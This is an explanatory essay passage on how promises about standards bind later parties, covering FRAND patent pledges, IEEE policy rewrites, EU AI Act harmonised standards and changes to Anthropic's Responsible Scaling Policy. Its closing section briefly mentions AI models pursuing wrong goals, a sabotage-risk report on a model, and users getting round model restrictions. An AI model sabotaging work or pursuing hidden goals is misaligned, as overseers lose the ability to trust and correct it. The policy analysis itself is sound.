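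English courts have enforced promises made to ETSI, the European body behind many mobile phone standards. In the leading case, which reached the UK Supreme Court in 2020, Unwired Planet sued Huawei over patents it had bought from Ericsson. The law firm Pinsent Masons considers the English approach favourable to owners. Once a court finds that a user has infringed a valid, essential patent, the owner can immediately get an injunction stopping sales of the product, unless the user commits to accepting whatever licence the court decides is FRAND.

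Users can also wait for the owner to sue and raise the promise as a defence, or they can complain to a competition authority.

### The thousand-dollar licence

In 1994 an IEEE working group was designing Fast Ethernet, which would carry data across office networks ten times faster than the original Ethernet. The group wanted new equipment to work with old, which required autonegotiation, in which the devices at each end of a cable exchange information and configure themselves to suit each other. The chip maker National Semiconductor offered its own method, NWay. The group had several alternatives and also considered leaving the feature out. National's representatives said that if the group chose NWay, anyone could license it for a single payment of $1,000, and the company confirmed this in a letter of 7 June 1994. According to the *Complaint* (2008) of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC),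 which enforces competition and consumer protection law, members relied on the offer when they voted for NWay.

IEEE published the standard in 1995, and manufacturers built NWay into hundreds of millions of devices. In 1998 National transferred the patents to Vertical Networks, a start-up founded by former National employees. Vertical had a copy of the 1994 letter, and the contract included a warning that IEEE standards might "encumber" some of the patents. Vertical was short of money by late 2001, and in March 2002 it wrote to IEEE offering licences on "reasonable terms and conditions" and claimed that this offer superseded National's letter. It listed about 64 target companies, demanded per-unit royalties from many of them, and rejected payments of $1,000 from several that tried to accept the original offer. Vertical expected to earn more than $20 million a year, whereas 64 licences at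 National's price would have brought in a one-time total of $64,000.

In late 2003 the patents passed to Negotiated Data Solutions, or N-Data, a company owned by the lawyer who had represented Vertical in the 1998 negotiations. N-Data also refused to license NWay for $1,000.

In January 2008 the FTC voted three to two to bring and settle a case against N-Data. It relied on a broad law against unfair methods of competition and unfair practices, rather than alleging a breach of the main antitrust statute. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2008) argued that N-Data was coercing companies that had no practical alternative to NWay. N-Data's demands could cost these companies millions of dollars that they could not have foreseen when they adopted the standard. The FTC doubted that lawsuits over the contract would be enough, because many of the injured companies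 had no direct contract with the owner. Companies may also have little reason to fight a royalty that their competitors pay too, since they can pass it on to customers.

The FTC stressed that breaking a promise is not by itself illegal under this law. The agency would probably have had no case if National's offer had not affected the choice of technology, or if users could have protected themselves.

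Under the settlement, N-Data had to offer a company the $1,000 licence before enforcing the patents against it. If the company ignored the offer for 120 days, N-Data could sue, but had to offer a $35,000 licence at the same time. N-Data could seek more only if the company let that offer lapse too. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2008) also made N-Data honour promises that earlier owners of any of its patents had made about proposed standards. N-Data could sell the NWay patents only as a whole, to a single buyer who agreed in writing to obey the order.

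FTC Chairman Deborah Platt Majoras voted against the settlement. In her *Dissenting Statement of Chairman Majoras* (2008), she pointed out that nobody accused National of deceiving the working group in 1994. Other patent owners had changed their letters in those years, and IEEE had posted Vertical's letter on its website after asking for changes, none of them about the $1,000. No company had tried to take up National's offer before 2002, and only one ever paid materially more than $1,000. Majoras also objected to using consumer protection law on behalf of large computer manufacturers. The majority disputed this account of the facts, but N-Data settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided who was right.

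The lack of early takers is weak evidence about whether the working group relied on the offer, because companies have no reason to hurry while the owner demands nothing. IEEE's response to Vertical is a better argument for the dissent, since IEEE had received the promise but did not defend it. Kovacic (2008), the other dissenter, warned in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner William E. Kovacic* that private parties might use the FTC's theory to claim triple damages under state laws. He also thought the FTC had reasoned less carefully because it expected N-Data to settle. The case is therefore a weak precedent, although it restored the $1,000 price.

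### Clauses that bind the buyer

In the *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2008), the FTC majority warned that when respected companies left a business, their patents could pass to owners more interested in exploiting lock-in than in keeping promises. IEEE had made letters of assurance irrevocable in January 2002, two months before Vertical wrote to it, but the new rule did not specify whether it covered older letters. A later update, described in ElectricNet's *IEEE Enhances Standards Patent Policy To Permit Fuller Disclosure On Licensing*, also required patent owners to give notice of their promises.

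IEEE now intends a letter to bind every later owner of the patent. A seller must tell the buyer about the letter or bind the buyer to it by contract, and must require the buyer to do the same in any later sale. A company may not transfer a patent to escape its promise. But the seller can give notice with a general statement that the patents are subject to any existing encumbrances, which mainly stops buyers from claiming that they didn't know about the letter. National's 1998 contract contained a similar statement, and Vertical still tried to raise the price. IEEE SA's *Understanding Patent Issues During IEEE Standards Development* (2014) states that the original owner is not responsible if a later one fails to pass the notice on.

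ETSI's firmer policy treats a FRAND promise as an encumbrance that binds all later owners, even if the seller leaves it out of the contract. Some countries' laws may not recognise this, so the policy also requires sellers to write the obligation into every transfer contract.

An IEEE letter lasts at least until the standard becomes inactive, but it carries over to a new edition only if that edition uses the technology in the same way and the same patents are still essential. A group that wants to use the technology in a different IEEE standard must request a new letter, and according to a note by IEEE, a letter does not cover another body's modified version. A later committee can therefore keep the old terms by leaving the technology unchanged, but if it improves the technology, it may need a new letter from an owner who now knows how valuable the patent has become.

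### IEEE rewrites its policy

A letter of assurance is irrevocable, but IEEE can change the policy that sets its terms. The standards board can recommend a change by a two-thirds vote, and the board of governors above it must approve. Willingmyre's *Giving Process Its Due When An SDO Changes Rules Of The Game* recounts how the standards board approved a new patent policy in August 2014 by 14 votes to 5. IEEE rejected two appeals against the process, and the policy took effect on 15 March 2015.

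*IEEE Amends Its Patent Policy, Effective January 1* (Comparative Patent Remedies, 2022) explains that IEEE's 2015 policy called for royalties to take account of the smallest saleable product that uses the invention, such as a Wi-Fi chip rather than a whole laptop. The policy also restricted injunctions. Critics such as Madigan and Mossoff argued that this effectively made patent owners give up the right to stop deliberate unauthorised use. IEEE relaxed both rules in September 2022, effective January 2023.

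| Letter submitted | Guidance on royalties | When the owner may seek an injunction |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2015 | A reasonable rate, not defined further | Not covered by the policy |
| From then until the end of 2022 | Recommends considering the smallest saleable product | If the user refuses to take part in court proceedings, including a first appeal, or to obey the result |
| From 2023 | The smallest saleable product or another appropriate level, both optional | If the user is unwilling to negotiate in good faith |

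Letters that IEEE accepted before its policy changed in March 2015 kept their old terms, and patent owners did not have to replace them. An owner could submit a second letter with different terms, but it would be bound by both letters, and each user could choose between them. From June 2019 until the end of 2022, owners could also submit new letters on the pre-2015 terms for projects that IEEE approved before the change. Patents in the same standard could therefore be subject to different rules.

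A 2023 critique in Competition Policy International called the 2022 changes relatively minor in substance but likely to invite abuse. They probably were minor for royalties, since the 2015 guidance had never been mandatory. But the new rule on injunctions is more favorable to patent owners. Previously, users who cooperated with the courts were safe from an injunction until after a first appeal. Now an owner can argue earlier that a user is not negotiating in good faith, though going to court does not by itself show bad faith.

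The board of governors made one decision in 2022 that affected existing letters. IEEE SA's *IEEE Announces Decision on Its Standards-related Patent Policy* (2022) covers two companies that have given letters for the same standard under different policies. Neither company has a greater right to seek an injunction against the other, and the less restrictive rule applies to both, as far as the law allows. Suppose company A gave a letter in 2016 and company B gave one in 2023. A can now seek an injunction against B under the looser 2023 rule, although A promised more in its letter. Users who have given no letter keep the full benefit of A's promise.

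The US Justice Department was less consistent. It reviewed the new policy favourably in February 2015, then replaced that review in September 2020 with a letter that described the policy's terms as friendly to implementers (Haas and Singh 2023). In April 2021, under a new administration, it reclassified the 2020 letter as "advocacy" and apparently reinstated the 2015 review. Companies that had relied on the department's view had no contract to enforce, unlike those that had relied on a letter of assurance.

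### Did owners stop contributing?

Supporters and critics of the 2015 policy cite different measures of its effects. ACT | The App Association's *IEEE Must Keep Its 2015 Patent Policy Updates* (2021) cites figures showing that technical contributions to IEEE standards fell in 2013 and 2014, rose after the change and reached a record in 2017. Unified Patents' *Comprehensive Empirical Study on Multiple SSO IPR Policy Revisions Shows No Effect* summarises research by Timothy Simcoe and Qing Zhang, who found little or no measurable decline in participation after the IEEE change or after the W3C switched from FRAND to royalty-free licensing in 2003.

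Bonani (2023), in *Standard-Setting and the Incentives to Innovate*, estimates that IEEE's 2015 patent policy change reduced standard-related patenting by 40.4%, based on a comparison of companies that had declared patents essential to IEEE standards with similar companies that had not. Patent owners also became less willing to make promises. Sisvel's *IEEE 2015 IPR Policy* quotes the Justice Department's finding that 77% of patent owners' letters about Wi-Fi between January 2016 and June 2019 refused a licensing assurance. As a result, the American National Standards Institute declined to approve two proposed Wi-Fi amendments in 2019. A critic of the policy writing on JD Supra reports that 14 of the 15 companies that gave ordinary assurances in early 2021 chose the pre-2015 terms.

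Most of these sources have a stake in the dispute. ACT campaigned for the policy, Sisvel earns its money by licensing patents, and Simcoe and Zhang had support from Unified Patents, which challenges patents. But the findings are compatible, because a company can keep sending engineers and proposals while it patents less or refuses to promise anything. The share of refusals is measured in letters rather than patents or companies, so a few owners could account for many of the refusals. The refusals are still a bad sign for later committees, which inherit patents that nobody has promised to license. IEEE could tighten the terms for future promises but could not make owners give them.

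### A right to use, with no duty to keep

A patent promise controls access to a technology but does not oblige a later committee to keep using it. IEEE could have dropped NWay from any later edition, and National would have had no right to object. According to the FTC, later editions kept it so that new equipment would still work with equipment already in use. The promise may have helped NWay last, since a guaranteed price of $1,000 left little reason to look for an alternative.

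Some AI protocols offer similar protection through open licences. Agent2Agent and newer contributions to the Model Context Protocol use the Apache License 2.0, which grants copyright and patent licences described as perpetual and irrevocable. Unlike someone relying on a FRAND promise, the user already has the licence and pays nothing. The patent licence covers only contributors' patents, so a company that never contributed can still demand royalties, and it ends if the user sues anyone for patent infringement over the same work.

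The Model Context Protocol originally used the MIT licence, which mentions neither patents nor irrevocability. When the project adopted the Apache licence, earlier contributions stayed under the MIT licence unless the contributors agreed to the change. The maintainers control what goes into the next version of the protocol, but they cannot change the terms of other people's earlier contributions on their own.

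Developers also use these licences for model weights, the learned numbers needed to run an AI model. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under the Apache licence in August 2025. Meta kept more control over Llama 3.1 and can terminate the licence if a user breaks its terms. Even an irrevocable licence covers only the weights already released. Alibaba released many of its Qwen2.5 models under the Apache licence, but offered the more capable Qwen2.5-Max only through its own services.

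A patent owner who promises too low a price bears most of the loss, but if a developer releases weights and later learns that the model is useful to attackers, other people may bear much of it. The developer can stop distributing the model but cannot withdraw an irrevocable licence from anyone who already has a copy, and revoking a revocable one would stop only the users who comply.

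## What happens when law refers to a standard

An irrevocable licence lets people use a standard, but a law can require them to. Legislators may order companies to follow a named standard, accept compliance with it as proof that a company has met a broader legal duty, or give companies that follow it a defence in court. In each case, a document that experts wrote for voluntary use gains legal force, and the committee that wrote it no longer fully controls its effects.

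### The edition in the law and the edition on sale

Anyone who writes a standard into law has to decide which edition they mean. A dated reference names one edition, and a later edition has no legal effect until somebody amends the law. An undated reference means whichever edition is current, so the standards body changes the law each time it revises its document.

US federal agencies have to use dated references. When an agency "incorporates by reference" a private standard, the standard binds people as if the agency had printed it in the regulation. Under part 51 of title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the incorporation covers only the edition that the Director of the Federal Register has approved, not later revisions. The agency must state the document's title, date and edition, according to the eCFR, the government's online version of its regulations. To switch to a newer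 edition, the agency has to publish a notice and seek approval again, according to Counsel Stack's *How does an agency change or remove an approved incorporation?* (2022).

Agencies often don't update their rules when the standards they refer to change. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (1979) introduced new procedures to keep incorporated material up to date, but some of it still became outdated. In February 2022, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed to update its rule on forklift trucks, which still required new trucks to meet the 1969 edition of an American national standard, although many newer editions had come out since.

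OSHA had adopted the 1969 edition in 1971, under a law that gave it two years to turn existing consensus standards into regulations without the usual public consultation. Replacing one of these regulations does require consultation, so Congress made them harder to replace than to adopt, though it surely didn't intend to protect a forklift standard for half a century. The practical harm was limited because OSHA doesn't penalise employers who follow a newer edition that protects workers at least as well, but those employers depend on the agency's leniency.

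Undated references never become outdated in this way. The objection to them is that they let a private body write law that no legislator has seen. In 1919 the Supreme Court of Kansas struck down a statute that required electrical wiring to follow the National Electrical Code, because the statute gave the legislature's power to the private association that revised the code.

American legislators have accepted future editions more readily where they control how the private body works. Companies listed on US stock exchanges follow accounting rules that a private board can change without a vote in Congress. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, however, the federal securities regulator may recognise such a board only if it meets certain conditions, including that most of its trustees have no recent ties to accounting firms. As a compromise, a 2018 Ohio law gives companies that follow a recognised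 cybersecurity framework a defence if hackers steal their data, and a year to adopt each revision of the framework.

### How a European standard gains legal force

The EU usually writes broad requirements into its laws and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. About 3,650 of the roughly 27,000 European standards have this role, according to Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*. For the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes these steps:

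1. The Commission sends the European standards bodies a request that lists the legal requirements it wants standards to cover.
2. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards. Commission officials attend its meetings as counsellors and observers but do not draft.
3. Once CEN and CENELEC have published a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act.
4. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
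5. From then on, authorities must presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. This is the presumption of conformity in Article 40 of the Act.

One standard, EN 18286, has completed the whole route. It describes a quality management system for companies that provide AI systems, and it was the first standard to support the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the citation took effect on 14 October, as Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers who implement it will be presumed to comply with Article 17, the Act's article on quality management.

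Companies may show that they comply without using a harmonised standard, but this can be expensive. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, without an outside inspector, if it has applied harmonised standards. If that product is a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer keeps this option only if it also applies harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for such systems.

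The presumption constrains future regulators at least as much as it constrains companies. The European Commission notes that the presumption shifts the burden of proof, so authorities have to show that a company that followed the standard still broke the law. If officials in 2030 consider EN 18286 too weak, they cannot simply demand more from a company that follows it. The Commission would first have to restrict or withdraw the standard's citation, which a member state or the European Parliament can request through a formal objection.

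JTC 21 has also lost some control, because the citation is a dated reference to EN 18286:2026. The committee can revise the standard under its ordinary rules, but companies would gain no legal benefit from the new edition until the Commission had assessed and cited it. Companies that stayed with the 2026 edition would keep the presumption of conformity until the Commission withdrew the old citation. The Commission can therefore preserve the old text's legal effect on its own by leaving that citation in place.

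Because the drafters are in effect writing part of a law, people outside the committee have taken more interest in who they are. According to Gândul, EU courts have held that standards referred to in EU law are part of that law and that the public must have free access to them. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, took up a complaint from people who had written a report on the AI standards. They had asked the Commission which transparency rules apply to CEN and CENELEC and how varied the experts in JTC 21 are. In November 2026 the Ombudsman called on the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*).

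### Late standards move the law

In May 2023, before the Act had passed, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and in June 2025 the Commission extended it to August, which they also missed. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, lists EN 18286, on quality management, as the only standard cited so far and the rest as still under development, even though CEN and CENELEC had adopted a faster procedure a year earlier. EN 18286 may have come first because quality management depends less than the other areas on knowing how to measure a model's behaviour.

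The Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the aim was to have standards and guidelines ready before the rules applied. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dates from 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The reasons given in its preamble include the delayed standards and member states' slowness in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

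| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Those in listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Those in products that other EU safety laws cover (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission had proposed a more flexible schedule, described in CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. Duties for the listed uses would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and duties for regulated products twelve months after, with the dates in the table as the latest possible start. Suppose CEN and CENELEC published the remaining standards at the end of 2026, and the Commission took three months to assess them, as it did with EN 18286. The duties for hiring systems would then have begun in early October 2027, two months earlier than they now will.

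Many of the experts who draft the standards work for companies that will have to obey the rules. Under the flexible version, those companies could have put off their own duties by drafting slowly. With fixed dates, they gain nothing from delay, because the duties will begin whether or not the standards are ready.

That assumes companies believe the dates. Legislators have already postponed the duties once because the standards were late, much as the government in Kydland and Prescott's example builds dams once people have built houses on the flood plain. A company deciding how much to spend on preparing for December 2027 may reasonably wonder whether legislators will postpone them again. Under the preamble, the Commission is to have supporting measures ready in time to avoid further delays, but a later Parliament and Council could still change the dates.

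The sixteen-month postponement also lets more products qualify for a lasting exemption from the Act's high-risk rules. The rules do not apply to a system that was already on the market when the duties began, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that sells the first copy of a hiring tool on 1 December 2027 can go on selling identical copies for years without meeting the requirements, while a rival that launches a similar tool a day later must comply at once. Among exempt systems, only those intended for public authorities have a final deadline to comply, 2 August 2030. Most AI products change too often to stay exempt for long, but the exemption gives companies a reason to avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make a system safer.

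### The Commission's own specifications

The European Commission's *Article 41* lets the Commission bypass the standards bodies by issuing "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. It sets two conditions. The first is that the Commission has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline, delivered something that doesn't match the request, or paid too little attention to fundamental rights. The second is that the Official Journal contains no citation of a standard on the same requirements, and the Commission doesn't expect to publish such a citation within a reasonable period. A committee of member states then votes on the Commission's text.

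A provider that departs from a common specification has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent. But the specification is meant to be temporary. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the specification. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40*, describes common specifications as an exceptional fallback.

The Commission's power under Article 41 is useful mainly as a threat, and so far the threat has not been very strong. CEN and CENELEC have missed their deadlines, which satisfies the first condition for using the power. But they were aiming to finish the delayed drafts by the end of 2026, so the Commission could hardly claim to expect no standards within a reasonable period. It also cannot use Article 41 for quality management, because the article covers only the requirements for high-risk systems themselves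 and the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models.

According to European Parliament Research, by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Without a request, it cannot issue common specifications. It instead refers developers to a voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

*Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission has proposed to repeal the 2012 regulation on European standards, on which Articles 40 and 41 rely for their procedures. The new rules would set clearer deadlines and clarify when the Commission may use common specifications. They would also let it use specifications from outside the European system, and would allow other standards organisations to contribute where a need is urgent. The Commission hopes to cut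 the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. Parliament and the member states still have to agree. If they do, CEN and CENELEC would lose some of the influence they have as the only organisations that can supply the standards the law relies on.

### How international standards limit national ones

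Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a member that regulates products must use relevant existing international standards as a basis for its rules. It may depart from them if they would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as safety. A rule that follows an international standard for such an aim is presumed not to obstruct trade unnecessarily. Under the agreement's code of practice, national standards bodies should start from international standards in the same way.

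The duty to use international standards can apply to rules older than the 1995 WTO agreement that created it. In 1989 the European Community reserved the name "sardines" for tins of one species, which lives mainly around European coasts. An international food standard allowed other species to be sold under the name with a qualifier, as in "Pacific sardines". Peru, which exported a Pacific species, brought a case and won in 2002. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the duty applies to existing regulations as well as new ones. It also held that the complaining country must prove that the international standard would have worked. The EU then changed its rule.

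The duty is therefore closer to a requirement to give reasons than to a prohibition, and it has weakened. The Appellate Body stopped hearing new appeals in December 2019, so a government that loses a case can often keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing. The agreement covers goods, and it is doubtful that this includes an AI model that customers use over the internet.

The EU's treatment of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI systems, shows that a regulator can decline to use an existing standard. The European Commission prefers to rely on international standards, but it decided that the goals and definitions of this one did not fit the quality management that the AI Act requires, so it asked for a new European standard, which became EN 18286. The drafters tried to help companies that had already adopted ISO/IEC 42001. According to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286,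 Artificial Intelligence*, the draft includes notes for these companies and an annex that maps the draft's structure to the international standard. The mapping should make it cheaper for them to switch.

Inside Europe the limits on national standards bodies are much stricter. They may not publish a national standard that conflicts with a harmonised one, and they must withdraw conflicting standards within a reasonable time. CEN and CENELEC members must also adopt every European standard as a national one, even if they voted against it, whereas ISO members do not have to adopt ISO standards. Estonia's standards body, EVS, had its edition of EN 18286 ready by August 2026 (*EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act*, 2026). The European rule formally constrains later national committees, since a committee that dislikes EN 18286 can only seek a majority in Europe to revise it.

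### American state laws and the "latest version"

The United States has no general federal law on AI, but several states reward companies that follow either ISO/IEC 42001 or the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the federal standards agency. The NIST framework is a voluntary guide that divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Both documents date from 2023 and are due for formal review by 2028.

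Revising ISO/IEC 42001 requires a vote of national bodies, but NIST is part of the Department of Commerce and takes instructions from the administration, so a president can have its framework rewritten without a vote. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Federal law limits such changes, because it requires NIST to write the framework, update it periodically, and define terms such as fairness and bias.

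This matters to the states because of how they drafted their laws:

| Law | NIST text | ISO/IEC standard | What following one does for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205, as passed in 2024 | Latest version | ISO/IEC 42001, no edition named | Helps to show that its risk policy is reasonable, and supports a defence if it finds and fixes a violation |
| Montana SB 212, 2025 | Latest version | An AI standard, no edition named | Helps to satisfy the duty to have a reasonable risk policy for AI that controls critical infrastructure |
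| Texas HB 149, 2025 | Most recent version of the framework's supplement on generative AI | None named, but other recognised frameworks count | Supports a defence if its own internal review finds the violation |

All three laws refer to the NIST text without fixing an edition, so federal officials can change what counts as good practice under state law. The effect is most striking in Colorado, whose law was about discrimination by AI systems. The 2023 framework asks organisations to prioritise diversity, equity and inclusion when managing AI risks. If NIST deleted that passage, a company in Colorado could ignore it and still follow the latest version. Colorado's legislators wrote the reference to the latest version in 2024, before anyone had told NIST to delete the passage. They may have wanted to keep their law up to date, but they tied it to the decisions of NIST's future leaders.

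The reference to ISO/IEC 42001 is less clear. Because legislators wrote "latest version" for one document but not the other, a court might conclude that they meant the ISO edition that existed in 2024. That reading would also avoid the problem that the Kansas court found with undated references to private codes. But if ISO and IEC replace the 2023 edition and let the old certificates lapse, as they did with ISO/IEC 27001, a company that kept to the old edition might still have its legal defence but no current certificate to prove that it had followed the standard.

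Companies also cannot count on the laws themselves staying the same. Colorado postponed SB 24-205 before it took effect, and *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) described a state task force that was preparing changes to it. A company that adopted ISO/IEC 42001 mainly to qualify for the Colorado defence could lose that defence if the legislature removed it.

### Would early standards fix poor designs?

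Writing standards into law while a technology is young could make poor early choices hard to undo. Faveri and colleagues argue that AI rulemakers face a dilemma, because new rules make an already crowded field more confusing, while copying existing rules simplifies the field but entrenches those rules further. Tamura's study of Japanese standards is consistent with this worry. Standards cited in legislation tended to last longer, though that may be partly because legislators choose to cite standards on stable subjects.

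Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for shared technical standards on AI risk. They want every AI system to carry a machine-readable label that reports its biases, its energy consumption and the origin of its data. They accept that companies already in the market can capture a standard and use it to keep smaller rivals out. In response, they propose building the label from separate modules with version numbers, so that a committee can replace one part without reopening the rest. The label would report measurements, and each country would decide which results are acceptable.

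Separating the measurement from the legal threshold is a good idea, since a country could tighten its limits without waiting for a committee. But someone still has to decide what to measure. A label limited to bias, energy and data would not show a regulator whether a model can help an attacker break into a computer network. Version numbers would let a later committee add that measurement, but a law that named version 1 would not cover the addition. For example, the forklift standard cited in OSHA's regulation went through many editions, but the regulation still cited the 1969 one.

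Another common reply is that standards should specify results and leave the methods open. The AI Act does some of this, because its legal requirements are general and the Commission can cite a better standard without going back to Parliament. That is an advantage over writing test methods into a statute. The approach is harder to follow in the standards themselves, because a required result means little without a test for it, and tests for AI models go out of date quickly. Wasi and colleagues point out that a security standard such as ISO/IEC 27001 covers how an organisation works, while a standard for AI systems has to cover how a model behaves, which can change when people use it in ways that nobody tested.

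A standard like EN 18286 largely avoids this difficulty because it covers how a company organises its work. The standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity will not be able to avoid it. The Commission could put an expiry date on its citations of those standards. It would then have to decide every two or three years whether the test still detected anything, and an obsolete test would lose its legal force if nobody acted. Companies would be less certain how long their compliance work would remain valid, and JTC 21, which has already missed two deadlines, would have to revise its standards much faster than it wrote them.

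## How AI developers have revised their own safety frameworks

A company that writes its own safety rules can change them much faster than a committee like JTC 21 can revise a standard. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and was on its ninth version by July 2026. Five of those versions came out within five months. Anthropic keeps the old texts online and lists what changed in each, so readers can follow a promise from its first wording to its removal.

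### The promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) modelled version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The policy sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) according to the harm they could cause, and listed the safeguards each level required. Anthropic's best model at the time, Claude 2, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if, for example, it substantially increased the risk of a biological weapons catastrophe. Anthropic undertook to test for such abilities at least every three months, and to stop training a model if it came close to a level whose safeguards weren't ready. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind, and to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause.

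Anthropic allowed one exception, saying it might loosen its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as it could. Ordinary competition did not justify loosening the restrictions. Anthropic stated in a footnote that it would ignore other companies' language models when judging how much risk its own models added, because counting them could start a race to the bottom.

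Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the promise but made the exception much wider. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world. That is much more likely to happen than the earlier case of a rogue state about to destroy the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and work hard to persuade the US government to regulate, but it no longer had to consult any government first.

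This escape clause was in a footnote, while the opening lines described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The same words remained in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Someone who read only the first page would have thought the commitment much firmer than it was.

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, no longer contained the promise.

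| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Try interim measures first, then withdraw the model or pause training | No general promise to pause |
| When Anthropic may do less | An extreme emergency | A competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Most stronger safeguards are only recommendations to the whole industry |
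| What it must do then | Consult governments and explain itself publicly where possible | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate | Publish its reasons for going ahead |

Anthropic retained an unconditional promise to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections. It also promised two new kinds of document. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are and why it is going ahead with them. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company calls public but not binding.

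*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, describes the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did less. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. As with the review dates of ISO and IEEE standards, much depends on what happens when nobody can prove that the conditions for a change have been met. In that case, the strong safeguards that would have stayed in place under version 2.0 never start under version 3.0.

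### Who may change the policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the latest, has been in force since 8 July 2026. Under its terms, any change has to come from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who also decides how to interpret the policy. The board must then agree to the change, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the directors. This amendment rule has been much the same since 2023, and it gives the Trust a right to comment on a change but not to block it.

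Anthropic must publish a new version of its safety framework on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. Developers who use the Model Context Protocol normally get at least a year's notice.

In practice, the big change was slow. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, who remembered staff discussing something like version 3.0 in January 2025, thirteen months before it came out. Under the departure test, P was therefore far from zero, but it consisted of arguments inside the company, and outsiders could add to them only by complaining.

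### Moving the thresholds

Anthropic has also revised the conditions that trigger its promises, sometimes shortly before they would have mattered. Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the policy's first year. One round of tests finished three days late, and the company then extended the interval from three months to six so that testers wouldn't have to rush. The delay was trivial and the explanation is plausible, but Anthropic could extend a deadline it had just missed only because it sets its own deadlines.

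On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models against theft by sophisticated insiders or by insiders working for a foreign state. Previously, the standard had excluded only insiders who were both sophisticated and working for a foreign state. Eight days later, Anthropic released the first model to which it applied the standard. It argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting round a model's restrictions, and that few employees would be capable of stealing the model. That may well be right, but the company could have said so when it wrote the standard in October 2024.

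The threshold for AI that does AI research has changed the most. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company, if a model could fully replace one of its entry-level researchers, to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing the wrong goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the threshold. By then Anthropic had done some of the required work by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but the policy no longer obliged it to.

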